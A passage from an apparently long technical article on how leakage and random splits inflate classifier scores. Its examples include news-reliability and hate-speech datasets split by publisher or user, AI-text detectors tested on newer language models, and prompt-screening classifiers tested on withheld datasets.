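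A random split can also produce differences between models that nearly disappear on later traffic. ET-BERT led NetMamba by 0.035 on the random split, but by 0.0002 on later traffic (0.7456 against 0.7454). XGBoost had the highest accuracy on Czech traffic and the lowest on Orange's October traffic. Similarly, the ranking of loan models on familiar data often did not hold a year later.

No method has consistently won under stricter tests. On the 5G recordings, boosted trees using 13 summary figures scored 0.849 with recordings kept together, while every neural model scored between 0.54 and 0.60. On two datasets with time-based splits, the lookup trailed the best published method by 4.9 and 8.0 points. The best method was a small convolutional network on one dataset and LightGBM, which also uses boosted trees, on the other. Neither is a large pretrained model. The lookup also trailed by 7.3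 points on a randomly split dataset, so large gaps also occur without time-based splits.

A new model therefore needs at least a lookup and boosted trees as baselines on the same honest split. The lookup shows how well a method can score by matching near-copies alone, and boosted trees are often the stronger baseline. Jerabek and colleagues accept copies in the test set if they would also occur in use. Evaluation practice is changing only partly. *NetCoFi* (2026) presents a new traffic classifier and includes a test that keeps whole flows together, where the classifier's macro-F1 is 3.3 to 4.6 points above NetMamba's. But this test uses additional datasets and is separate from the main comparison on six benchmarks.

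## News articles and social media posts: when the label comes from the source

A classifier of encrypted traffic can score well by recognising which recording a flow came from. In many collections of news articles, a classifier only needs to recognise the publisher, because every article has its publisher's rating as its label. The people who build these collections often label articles this way because checking each one takes time and expertise. They take the ratings from services such as Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates whole news sites. Collections of social media posts can have nearly the same fault when a few accounts wrote most of the posts in one class, even if people labelled each post separately.

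Suppose a collection has 100 articles from each of ten publishers, five rated reliable and five unreliable. A classifier has learned to recognise the publishers by their typical phrases but has learned nothing about reliability. A random split puts articles from every publisher in both the training and test sets. If the classifier recognises the publisher of 90% of the test articles and guesses the labels of the rest, it gets 90% + 5% = 95% right. On articles from an eleventh publisher it can only guess, so it gets half of them right.

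Even the 95% only measures agreement with the publishers' ratings. Suppose half the articles come from unreliable publishers, and 40% of those contain false claims, against 2% of the rest. A classifier that identified every publisher would match all the labels but would be right about only 69% of the articles. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) give a real example in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*. In September 2018 the Daily Mail published a reliable report about a lawsuit against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen, much like the coverage on highly rated sites. The collection labels it unreliable because the newspaper has a low rating. A test that uses such labels can't show whether a classifier separates true from false articles by the same publisher.

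### Unreliable news split by publisher

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on NELA, a large collection of articles taken directly from news sites. They compared a random split with five splits that put each publisher's articles entirely on one side. They also tested the random split with the ratings shuffled among the publishers, so that ratings were unrelated to reliability. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model from 2019. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

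| Model and input | Random split | Split by publisher, mean (standard deviation) | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% (4.1) | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% (4.3) | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and text | 96.9% | 80.4% (11.9) | 95.0% |

With the full text, RoBERTa did almost as well on meaningless ratings as on real ones, so it could have reached nearly 97% by memorising publishers alone. But it also classified about 80% of articles from unseen publishers correctly, so it had learned something that applied beyond the publishers in its training data.

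Accuracy varied widely around that average, from below 60% on the worst of the five splits to above 90% on the best. A researcher who tried only one split could have concluded that the problem was solved or that the classifier was nearly useless. Zhou and colleagues found that the classifier did better on new publishers that resembled training publishers with the same rating. This finding is partly circular, because they measured resemblance using the trained model's own representation of the articles, which also determines its predictions.

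Splitting by date did not have the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues tested models trained on 2018 articles on each month of 2019, they found no clear link between accuracy and the time since training. They still recommend splitting by date too, because a longer gap or a major event such as the pandemic might have changed the result.

### Two accounts that wrote most of the hateful tweets

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular collection of tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither. They recovered 14,949 of the tweets, written by 1,590 users. One user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and another wrote 96% of the racist ones.

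Arango and colleagues imagined a classifier that recognises only these two users. It labels every tweet by the first as sexist, every tweet by the second as racist, and all other tweets as neither. About 20% of the tweets are sexist and 12% are racist. The classifier would miss 56% of the sexist tweets and 4% of the racist ones, or about 12% of all tweets (0.56 × 20% + 0.04 × 12%), and get the other 88% right. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 87%.

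They then repeated the tests of two published neural methods. Both original tests had leakage. The test of the 2017 method used features computed from the whole collection, and the test of the 2018 method used data in which hateful tweets had been duplicated before the split. The table gives macro-F1. The first two rows use three classes, and the last two combine sexist and racist tweets into one class.

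| Test | 2017 method | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Leakage removed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No user in both training and test | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Same, with at most 250 tweets per user and class, and hateful tweets from a second collection | 0.784 | 0.758 |

A coin toss would have scored about 0.49 on the test sets in the third row. The two methods did worse because they rarely flagged anything, catching only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. The test was also unusually hard because, in one of its three splits, almost all the hateful training tweets came from three accounts. The low scores therefore reflect a narrow training set as well as the absence of familiar users from the test sets.

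The recovery in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the second collection supplied nearly half of the hateful tweets and none of the other tweets. A classifier could therefore gain by recognising the collection, as with phishing data from mixed archives. A cleaner test used a third collection, from a 2019 competition called SemEval. Training on the new data instead of the old raised the F1 for hateful tweets in this collection from 0.21 to 0.53 for the 2017 method and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the 2018 method. But the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 54% to 53% for the 2017 method, so that method had only started to flag more tweets. For the 2018 method, the average rose from 53% to 60%, a real but modest improvement.

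Researchers who did not build a dataset often cannot run such tests. When Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, citing privacy and arguing that hate-speech detection should focus on language, not users. Replacing each username with a random number would reveal less and still let researchers split the data by user, although anyone who found the tweets online could recover the usernames.

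### Separating time from other changes on Reddit

The r/Fakeddit collection labels each Reddit post according to its subreddit, or forum, so everything from the subreddit for The Onion, a satirical newspaper, counts as satire. Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, used about 660,000 of its posts from 2008 to 2019, each with a title and an image. Their classifier combined features from a pretrained text model and a pretrained image model.

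They first compared a random split with one that tested on the newest posts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.78 for classifying posts as true or fake, and from 0.60 to 0.52 for six finer classes.

To find out why, they trained a model on posts up to May 2017 and tested it on five later periods of four to five months each. To remove the effect of changing class shares, they resampled the test sets to keep the shares the same in every period. To measure that effect alone, they used a program that ignored the posts and guessed according to the class shares in training. The table gives accuracy for true and fake posts.

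| | Nov 2017–Apr 2018 | May–Sep 2018 | Sep 2018–Feb 2019 | Feb–Jul 2019 | Jul–Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fake posts | 76% | 73% | 41% | 37% | 31% |
| Trained model | 82% | 79% | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| Trained model, constant class shares | 60% | 59% | 46% | 45% | 42% |
| Guessing program | 76% | 70% | 48% | 50% | 47% |

The model's accuracy fell sharply in the third period, as did the share of fake posts. That share, in the top row, is also the accuracy of calling every post fake, and the model beat it by only 6 to 11 points in any period. Changing class shares therefore explain most of the drop. Accuracy also fell when the shares were constant, so the posts themselves must have changed. Stepanova and Ross conclude that such a model would probably need retraining about once a year.

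But their method does not fully separate time from source. Since each subreddit has one label, the share of fake posts can change only if the mix of subreddits changes. Even if the class shares are kept constant, the mix of subreddits within each class can still change. In Stepanova and Ross's first experiment, the six-class models were more accurate in the later-period test than in the random one for 11 of the 20 subreddits that appear in both, even though overall accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. Part of the decline probably came from more posts in subreddits that were hard to classify, rather than from the models' age.

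The same problem affects their finding that manipulated images stay easy to detect over time. They suggest this is because photo-editing techniques change less than topics do. But all the manipulated images came from one subreddit, so a classifier that had learned to recognise that subreddit would produce the same result. Withholding whole subreddits from training would test this for the other classes, but there is no second subreddit of manipulated images to train on.

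### Whether stronger models reduce the gap

A more capable model might learn more about reliability, or it might just get better at recognising publishers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, RoBERTa with the full text lost 17 points of accuracy on unseen publishers, while logistic regression lost 10, but RoBERTa was still much more accurate.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a case in which the stronger model performed worse than the weaker one. The ISOT collection has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A field giving each article's subject predicts the label perfectly because the two classes use different subject names. Verma removed this field, the agency's name and duplicate articles, but a simple linear classifier still had an F1 of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered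 it only to 0.93. The remaining clues were spread across the writing style, including how Reuters attributed statements and how the other sites credited images.

Verma then compared a linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. One test used later articles. Another used new subjects, with Reuters political news for training and Reuters world news for testing. The fake articles used for training and testing also came from different subject categories. The F1 scores below are adjusted to the same share of fake articles. The last test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements.

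| Test | Linear, AUC | Linear, F1 | DistilBERT, AUC | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9995 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Later articles | 0.9993 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| New subjects | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.965 | 0.689 |
| LIAR | 0.562 | – | 0.569 | – |

As with NELA, the later period made almost no difference, since a publisher's style can stay the same for years. On new subjects, DistilBERT still ranked articles fairly well, but at its classification threshold it flagged 77% of the Reuters world news as fake. Its F1 on the tuning data was 0.9995, but those data came from the training subjects, so the score did not reveal this problem. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

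The test on new subjects still uses Reuters in both the training and test data, so it doesn't measure how the model handles a second reliable publisher. The LIAR result reflects both a change of source and a change from full articles to statements of about 18 words. DistilBERT is also very small by current standards, but Verma's explanation would apply to larger models trained on the same data. If no publisher in the training data has articles of both classes, a model gains nothing in training by judging truth instead of recognising publishers. Verma suggests building collections in which the same publisher has articles of both classes, for example by using an outlet's retracted or corrected articles.

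In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) were also suspicious when RoBERTa separated propaganda from mainstream news with 99.7% accuracy. They designed splits by publisher and by political leaning, and report that adding an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques improved on a simpler model that used only the text. Their propaganda came from five outlets, so a split by publisher leaves very few outlets to test on.

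### Publishers and events already known from pretraining

Large language models can classify news without training on collections of labelled articles, which avoids the shortcuts in those collections. But their pretraining data covers much of the public web, so it may include information about a publisher that the tester considers unseen.

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, only the web addresses of several thousand news outlets and asked it 18 questions about each. A classifier trained on the answers rated the factual accuracy of other outlets as low, mixed or high, and was right for 80.6% of them. Always answering "high" would have been right for 57.1%.

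These test outlets were new to the classifier, but GPT-3.5's training data may have included their articles, other people's opinions of them, or even the published ratings. The classifier made more mistakes on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States, which Mujahid and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior knowledge. Such knowledge can also help more with some labels than others. Given only an outlet's name, Llama 3 70B identified its political leaning 87% of the time but its factual accuracy only 56.5% of the time, slightly worse than always answering "high".

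A language model's rating of an outlet can also be biased. Among outlets that the rating company NewsGuard considers reliable, every language model tested in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) was much more likely to call an outlet unreliable if it leaned right.

Outlets that appeared after a model's pretraining give a better test. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes several such cases with Llama 3.3. The model rated gooddaytemple.com low in credibility, partly because it had no evidence that the site was well established. This matched the site's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, but the same reasoning would count against any honest new outlet. The model rated witneygazette.com medium after wrongly assuming from the name that it was a local news site for an English town.

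Testing on recent events has a similar problem, because a new claim may depend on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. The researchers had six language models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in each one with the evidence in the human fact-checker's article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims passed the thresholds on all three similarity measures. The highest figure was for Qwen3.5, whose training may have included text from those months. For the four models with published cut-off dates, all before October 2025, the range was 17% to 23%.

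One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it using his birth year and the minimum age for senators, both known for years. Another was about a town that had cancelled its New Year's fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a walrus.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and give a verdict on each claim. All six had a lower macro-F1 on the claims for which they had not produced sufficient evidence from memory. The gap ranged from 2.2 to 11.3 points and was statistically significant for four models. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best on the familiar claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest. On the 154 claims that were unfamiliar to all six by every measure, no model's macro-F1 exceeded 0.56. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, since claims about well-documented facts are probably easier to check by any method.

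He and colleagues call the familiar claims "contaminated", but the models' background knowledge is not always leakage. A fact-checking system in use would also have access to Barron Trump's birth year. If a fifth of next year's claims also depend on old facts, the score on all claims is the right estimate for that mixture, though the score on unfamiliar claims is the better estimate for breaking news. It would be leakage if the training data included the fact-checkers' verdicts on the test claims, since no verdict exists when a new claim first appears.

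Published cut-off dates are only a rough guide to what a model has read. *NeoQA* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes without giving it any articles. Accuracy dropped sharply for questions from around March 2023, although the model's stated cut-off was December 2023. Exposure to a benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on it. *DCR* (2025) estimated that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had substantial prior exposure to LIAR2, a later benchmark of the same kind as LIAR. But even models deliberately trained on LIAR2's test data reached only about 45% to 50% accuracy on its six classes.

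### When the source is legitimate evidence

Most articles that a news app handles come from publishers it has handled before, and a publisher's record is good evidence about its next article. For such an app, a test on unseen publishers is too pessimistic. If 90% of articles come from known publishers, Zhou and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa give

accuracy in use = 0.9 × 0.969 + 0.1 × 0.804 = 0.953

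The publisher split's 80.4% would understate this by about 15 points.

Zhou and colleagues reply that nobody needs a classifier for known publishers, because a developer can keep a list of unreliable ones and block them. A list of ratings for all known publishers would match every label that an article inherits from its publisher. Using that list for known publishers and RoBERTa for the rest would give the right label for 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.804 = 98.0% of articles. The list is more accurate than the classifier on known publishers and costs almost nothing, so the classifier is useful only for new publishers, and its accuracy on those is what matters to a buyer.

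This reply holds only if the app has a record of where each article came from. People also copy text into posts and messages without naming the source, and a classifier that recognises a publisher's style could then be useful. A list also cannot pick out the false articles of a generally reliable publisher, although a classifier trained on inherited labels isn't trained to do that either.

The case for using the source is stronger for social media, because a platform always knows which account wrote a post, and few accounts are so consistent that one label fits all their posts. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) argues for deliberately using a person's earlier posts to detect hate speech. It contrasts this with a random split of tweets, in which the classifier learns about a user only if some of that user's tweets happen to be in the training set. A fair test of using a person's history would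 include only earlier posts and moderators' earlier decisions, and would report results for new accounts separately, since a banned user can open a new account with no history.

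## Detectors of AI-written text: testing on language models released after training

A detector of AI-written text decides whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Recognising the source is therefore its task, whereas for a news classifier, recognising the publisher is a shortcut. But the detector's training data covers only a few language models, and people soon start using others.

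Developers usually collect human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people used AI to write, and have several language models rewrite each text. They then train a classifier, often a small pretrained model such as RoBERTa, to separate the rewrites from the originals. A language model released afterwards is a new sender, and all its text is later than the training data, so testing on that text is an out-of-universe-and-time test for the AI-written class. The human class also has unseen senders, such as writers from another profession or country, and the main danger for them is being falsely accused of using AI.

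### Trained classifiers and predictability scores

Some detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, for example by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If three words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity suggests AI. Newer methods of this kind, such as Binoculars, compare the predictions of two models.

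These methods fail when a model's text is hard to predict, even though they do not learn the habits of particular models. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 ready-made detectors on text from 11 models, with thresholds that flagged 5% of human texts. Average perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, was 9.1 for human texts, 3.4 for ChatGPT and 14.0 for MPT, an open model that wrote half its texts under a setting that discourages repetition. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of MPT's. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on GPT-2 caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts and 33.8% of GPT-4's. All these models are now old, but both failures, on text that is hard to predict and on models missing from the training data, are still relevant.

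### Withholding models and subjects

*MAGE* (2023), an early benchmark, covers 27 language models from seven families and ten kinds of human writing, such as restaurant reviews and news. Its tests withhold one model family or one kind of writing at a time. The table shows the results for its best detector, a trained classifier.

| Test | AUC | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
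| Familiar models and writing | 0.99 | 98.3% | 17.2% |
| Unseen model family | 0.95 | 89.9% | 16.7% |
| Unseen kind of writing | 0.93 | 98.8% | 62.0% |

The last two AUCs are close, but the detector made different kinds of errors. It missed more AI texts when the model family was unseen, and it labeled most of the human-written texts as AI-generated when the kind of writing was unseen.

FAID, a later benchmark, separates the two changes in a grid. A detector has to decide whether a text is human, AI-written or a mixture. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa on theses and paper abstracts and measured its accuracy in all four conditions:

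| | Familiar model families | Unseen model families |
|---|---|---|
| Theses and abstracts | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Essays from an English test | 72.7% | 67.7% |

The score fell by about 21 points when the kind of writing changed and by one when the models changed. However, one of the unseen model families, Google's Gemma, is related to Google's Gemini, which was in the training data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers. On five unseen models answering the same kind of question, RoBERTa's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993. On a different set of questions, the AUC of another classifier, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, close to chance.

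Tests on more recent models also show moderate losses. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical texts, withheld one model at a time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, o4-mini or GPT-5.1) and trained on the other 14. With thresholds that flagged 0.1% of human texts, its main detector lost 6.8 points on proofs and 4.1 on prose. But when it withheld o4-mini, from April 2025, the training data included newer models, so the design tests unseen senders but not a later period.

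### Twenty-three versions in order of release

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors following the order in which language models were released. They used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018. They kept each abstract and all its rewrites on the same side of the train-test split, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts.

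Detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors only on the same vendor's earlier versions, since only those are available when a new model is released. These detectors still caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in a new family from Meta.

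A detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and never updated still detected 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, while one trained on GPT-4 detected at most 0.6% of those by any version from GPT-5 onward. Because the decline was not gradual, a developer could test a detector on several successive releases without trouble and still see it fail on the next.

Such a release lowers a detector's overall detection rate more when more people use the new model. Suppose a detector catches 99% of text from older models. If a new model produces half of all AI-written manuscripts and the detector catches 26.6% of those, it catches 63% overall. If the new model produces only 2% of the manuscripts and the detector catches 3.8% of those, it catches 97% overall.

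Nakajima and Mizuno measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each pair of versions. The larger the divergence, the worse detectors transferred between the two (rank correlation −0.85). The vocabularies of GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from those of their nearest predecessors. A developer can get some warning of poor transfer by calculating the divergence from a sample of a new model's text on the day of release, although running the detector on the same sample is almost as easy.

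### High AUC and many false accusations

Shen and colleagues used RoBERTa to repeat *MAGE*'s test on unseen kinds of writing. The average AUC was 0.934, yet the detector rated 60.4% of the human texts at least 95% likely to be machine-written. They used the original benchmark's data, so this is not independent confirmation, but it shows that the problem was not limited to one classifier.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. A detector scores 100 human texts from an unseen group and 100 AI texts. Sixty of the human texts score 0.96 and forty score 0.03, while ninety of the AI texts score 0.99 and ten score 0.90. Then

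AUC = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags the writing of 60 of the 100 human authors as AI-generated. A threshold of 0.98 would flag none of them and still catch 90 of the AI texts, but a tester could learn this only by testing human texts from that group. The newsletter blocker's threshold failed for a similar reason, although the result in that case was missed trackers.

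In Shen and colleagues' test, a better threshold would have solved only part of the problem. When they set the threshold separately for each withheld kind of writing, so that the detector flagged 1% of those human texts, it caught 58.8% of the AI texts on average. The share ranged from 27.4% for one set of news articles to 86.6% for opinion posts on Reddit. Earlier, *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reported a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI texts at the same rate of false flags, and argued that the standard measure should be detection at a fixed rate of false flags. That measure is an improvement, but the rate is fixed only for the human texts used to set the threshold.

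If 10% of texts are AI-written, a detector with the error rates in the last row of the *MAGE* table has a precision of 15%, so 17 of every 20 texts it flags were written by people.

The best-known unseen group is people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found that seven detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups wrote on different topics, but simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays also made detectors flag more of them. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

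Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared manuscripts by non-native English-speaking researchers before and after professional editing, which held topic and author constant. Six of 13 freely available detectors each flagged at least 88% of the unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and four each flagged fewer than 1%. More fluent English doesn't reliably protect a writer from being flagged, since editing lowered the share flagged by one trained classifier from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, which scores how predictable the text is, from 25.2% to 31.6%.

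A detector can also easily keep its rate of false flags low by flagging very little. Binoculars flagged almost none of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Nakajima and Mizuno tested it alongside three other free detectors, and all four missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from each version.

Commercial detectors now wrongly flag far fewer human texts. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero had low false-positive rates on applications from before ChatGPT, but the rates rose if "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. Rates per applicant were higher because each applicant submits several essays. For example, if a detector wrongly flags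 0.5% of essays and its errors are independent, it flags at least one essay from about 3% of honest applicants who submit six.

However, these texts come from the same period as the human texts that detectors usually train on, so they can be used to test detectors on unseen writers but not on later writing. Later human text is hard to verify, because anyone might have used AI, so Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, simulated the problem with older abstracts. They trained a small classifier on abstracts from 2010, and it wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from that year and 26.6% of those from 2020. Changes in human writing may affect larger detectors less, since Pangram's estimate of AI use for 2025 was close to that of a method designed to adapt to such changes.

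### Classifiers that screen prompts

Companies also use classifiers to screen the prompts sent to a chatbot, so that it can refuse harmful requests. Developers train these classifiers on collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and the collections differ in format and subject. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether such classifiers work on a collection they were not trained on.

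Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets, merged two similar data sets, and trained 17 classifiers, each with one data set withheld. Each classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of a language model reading the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 under random cross-validation and 0.912 on the withheld data sets. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table compares accuracy for the six data sets that have their own test sets.

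| Data set | Other prompts from it in training | Whole data set withheld |
|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron emails are all harmless, and withholding them from training raised the share wrongly flagged from 0.8% to 17.4%. The people wrongly flagged are again from a group the classifier had not seen, in this case office workers.

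Eleven of the 17 data sets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can infer the label by recognising the data set. This can explain at most part of the gap, which was 12.5 points on five data sets with a better mix of both. Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling the scores of 17 classifiers that may not share a scale, as with default models retrained each year.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) uses a design that requires only one round of training. It trains on 18 data sets, keeps nine others entirely out of training and tuning, and removes duplicates between the two groups. The result depends on which nine the tester withholds. Precision is also not comparable between the two groups, because harmful prompts make up 3.5% of the unseen data sets and 16% of the familiar ones.

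### Whether retraining and broader data solve the problem

*DACTYL* (2025), which presents a collection of AI-written texts, argues for retraining detectors regularly. It compares detection to the long contest with social media bots, where nobody expects one detector to last. Developers of AI-text detectors can generate as much labelled text as they like as soon as a new model is available, whereas developers of spam filters must wait for user reports.

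In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, detectors retrained on the current and all earlier versions from one vendor caught a median of 99.3%. Critics reply that the next model is always untested. Detectors can take months to catch up. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of its abstracts as written or assisted by AI. Detection improved significantly with Pangram 3.3.2 in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts when the model was released, and Ren and colleagues suggest that different text lengths or prompts might explain the disagreement. By August, version 3.3.2 was missing 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The 23 versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study appeared about seven or eight weeks apart on average, so a detector retrained every two months would often face at least one newer version.

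Old models also need to stay in the training data. Detectors trained only on one of the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried several ways of covering all 23 versions at once:

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23, with a stricter joint threshold | About 1% | About 17% |
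| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

If the 23 detectors made independent errors, they would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of human abstracts. The actual figure is lower because the detectors often flag the same abstracts. Even so, adding a detector for each new model increases the number of false accusations.

The other proposed remedy is to train on a wider range of models, in the hope that the detector learns what they have in common. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) tested this by training on 12,000 texts from two, three, four or five model families and testing on two others. Its detector improved as the number of training families grew, and on one of the unseen families its lead over a standard classifier rose from 0.3 to 5.1 points. The study concludes that variety matters more than volume, but this experiment kept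 the volume fixed, so it supports only the claim that variety matters. The two test families also date from 2022.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on a wider variety of models helps detectors catch text from recent ones. A detector trained on all 11 versions released before GPT-5, from three vendors, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites. One trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6%, so adding the other two vendors made almost no difference. Variety seems to have helped more with Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on all the rewrites from 12 to 22 earlier versions missed between 44% and 67% of its rewrites, while one trained only on Meta's versions missed 96%, but the detectors trained on more versions also had more training text.

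Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three merged benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. The best merged detector had a higher AUC than the best detector trained on a single source on two of the four benchmarks, and a lower AUC on the other two. Fomin trained each prompt classifier on 16 data sets, and the classifiers still did much worse on a data set left out of training.

These results are consistent with each other if variety in the training data helps mainly when it happens to include text similar to the new source's. *LLMTrace* (2025) supports this explanation. Its detectors did no worse on text from newer models than on text from older ones, and the hardest texts came from small, old models that were rare in the training data.

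A few labelled examples from the new source can help more than many from elsewhere. In the FAID grid, some extra training on essays raised accuracy on essays from 72.7% to 91.5%. With only ten human and ten AI texts from each unseen kind of writing, Shen and colleagues used a combination of two detectors to raise the share of AI texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%, with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged. Those scores no longer measure performance on an unseen group, and the method needs texts that someone can confirm were written by humans.

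Frontier language models may make it unnecessary to train detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked such models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer.

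This is consistent with Pangram's poor results on rewritten abstracts, which combined a person's ideas with a model's wording. In a smaller sample of such texts, the leading models were only about 77% to 81% accurate. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because the company defines AI-edited text differently.

Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on 200 stories from after the models' training data ended than on older fiction. Some of the AI-written stories came from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which were also among the detectors, so this tests later texts more than later models. The models also agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 news articles published after every model in the study was released, but nobody knows who wrote those articles, so the models and Pangram could be making the same mistakes.

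## How much a single test can establish: senders, cut dates and thresholds

In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, AI-text detectors worked well on 18 of 20 new language-model versions and failed on the other two. Each version had rewritten 4,000 abstracts, plenty to measure how well a detector works on that version. But there are only 20 cases from which to estimate the chance that a detector will fail on the next version.

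A test of a spam filter on 3,000 messages from 30 unseen senders has the same limitation. If the filter misclassifies one sender's template, it will probably get nearly all of that sender's messages wrong. The hundredth message in that template adds almost no information about how the filter would do on messages from other senders.

### Effective sample size

A standard formula estimates how many independent messages such a test is worth:

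effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of test messages, m is the number from each sender, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the filter's results, right or wrong, on two messages from the same sender. It is 0 if one result gives no clue to the other, and 1 if the filter gets each sender's messages all right or all wrong. The denominator is the design effect, a term that *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish.

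With 100 messages from each of 30 senders and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 3,000 / 20.8, or about 144 independent messages. If the filter is 90% accurate on the test, a tester who treats all 3,000 messages as independent would report a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 91%. Using the effective sample size widens the interval to 85% to 95%.

The table shows how the effective sample size changes with the make-up of the test set, keeping ρ at 0.2.

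| Test set | Messages | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 senders, 100 messages each | 3,000 | 144 |
| 30 senders, 1,000 messages each | 30,000 | 149 |
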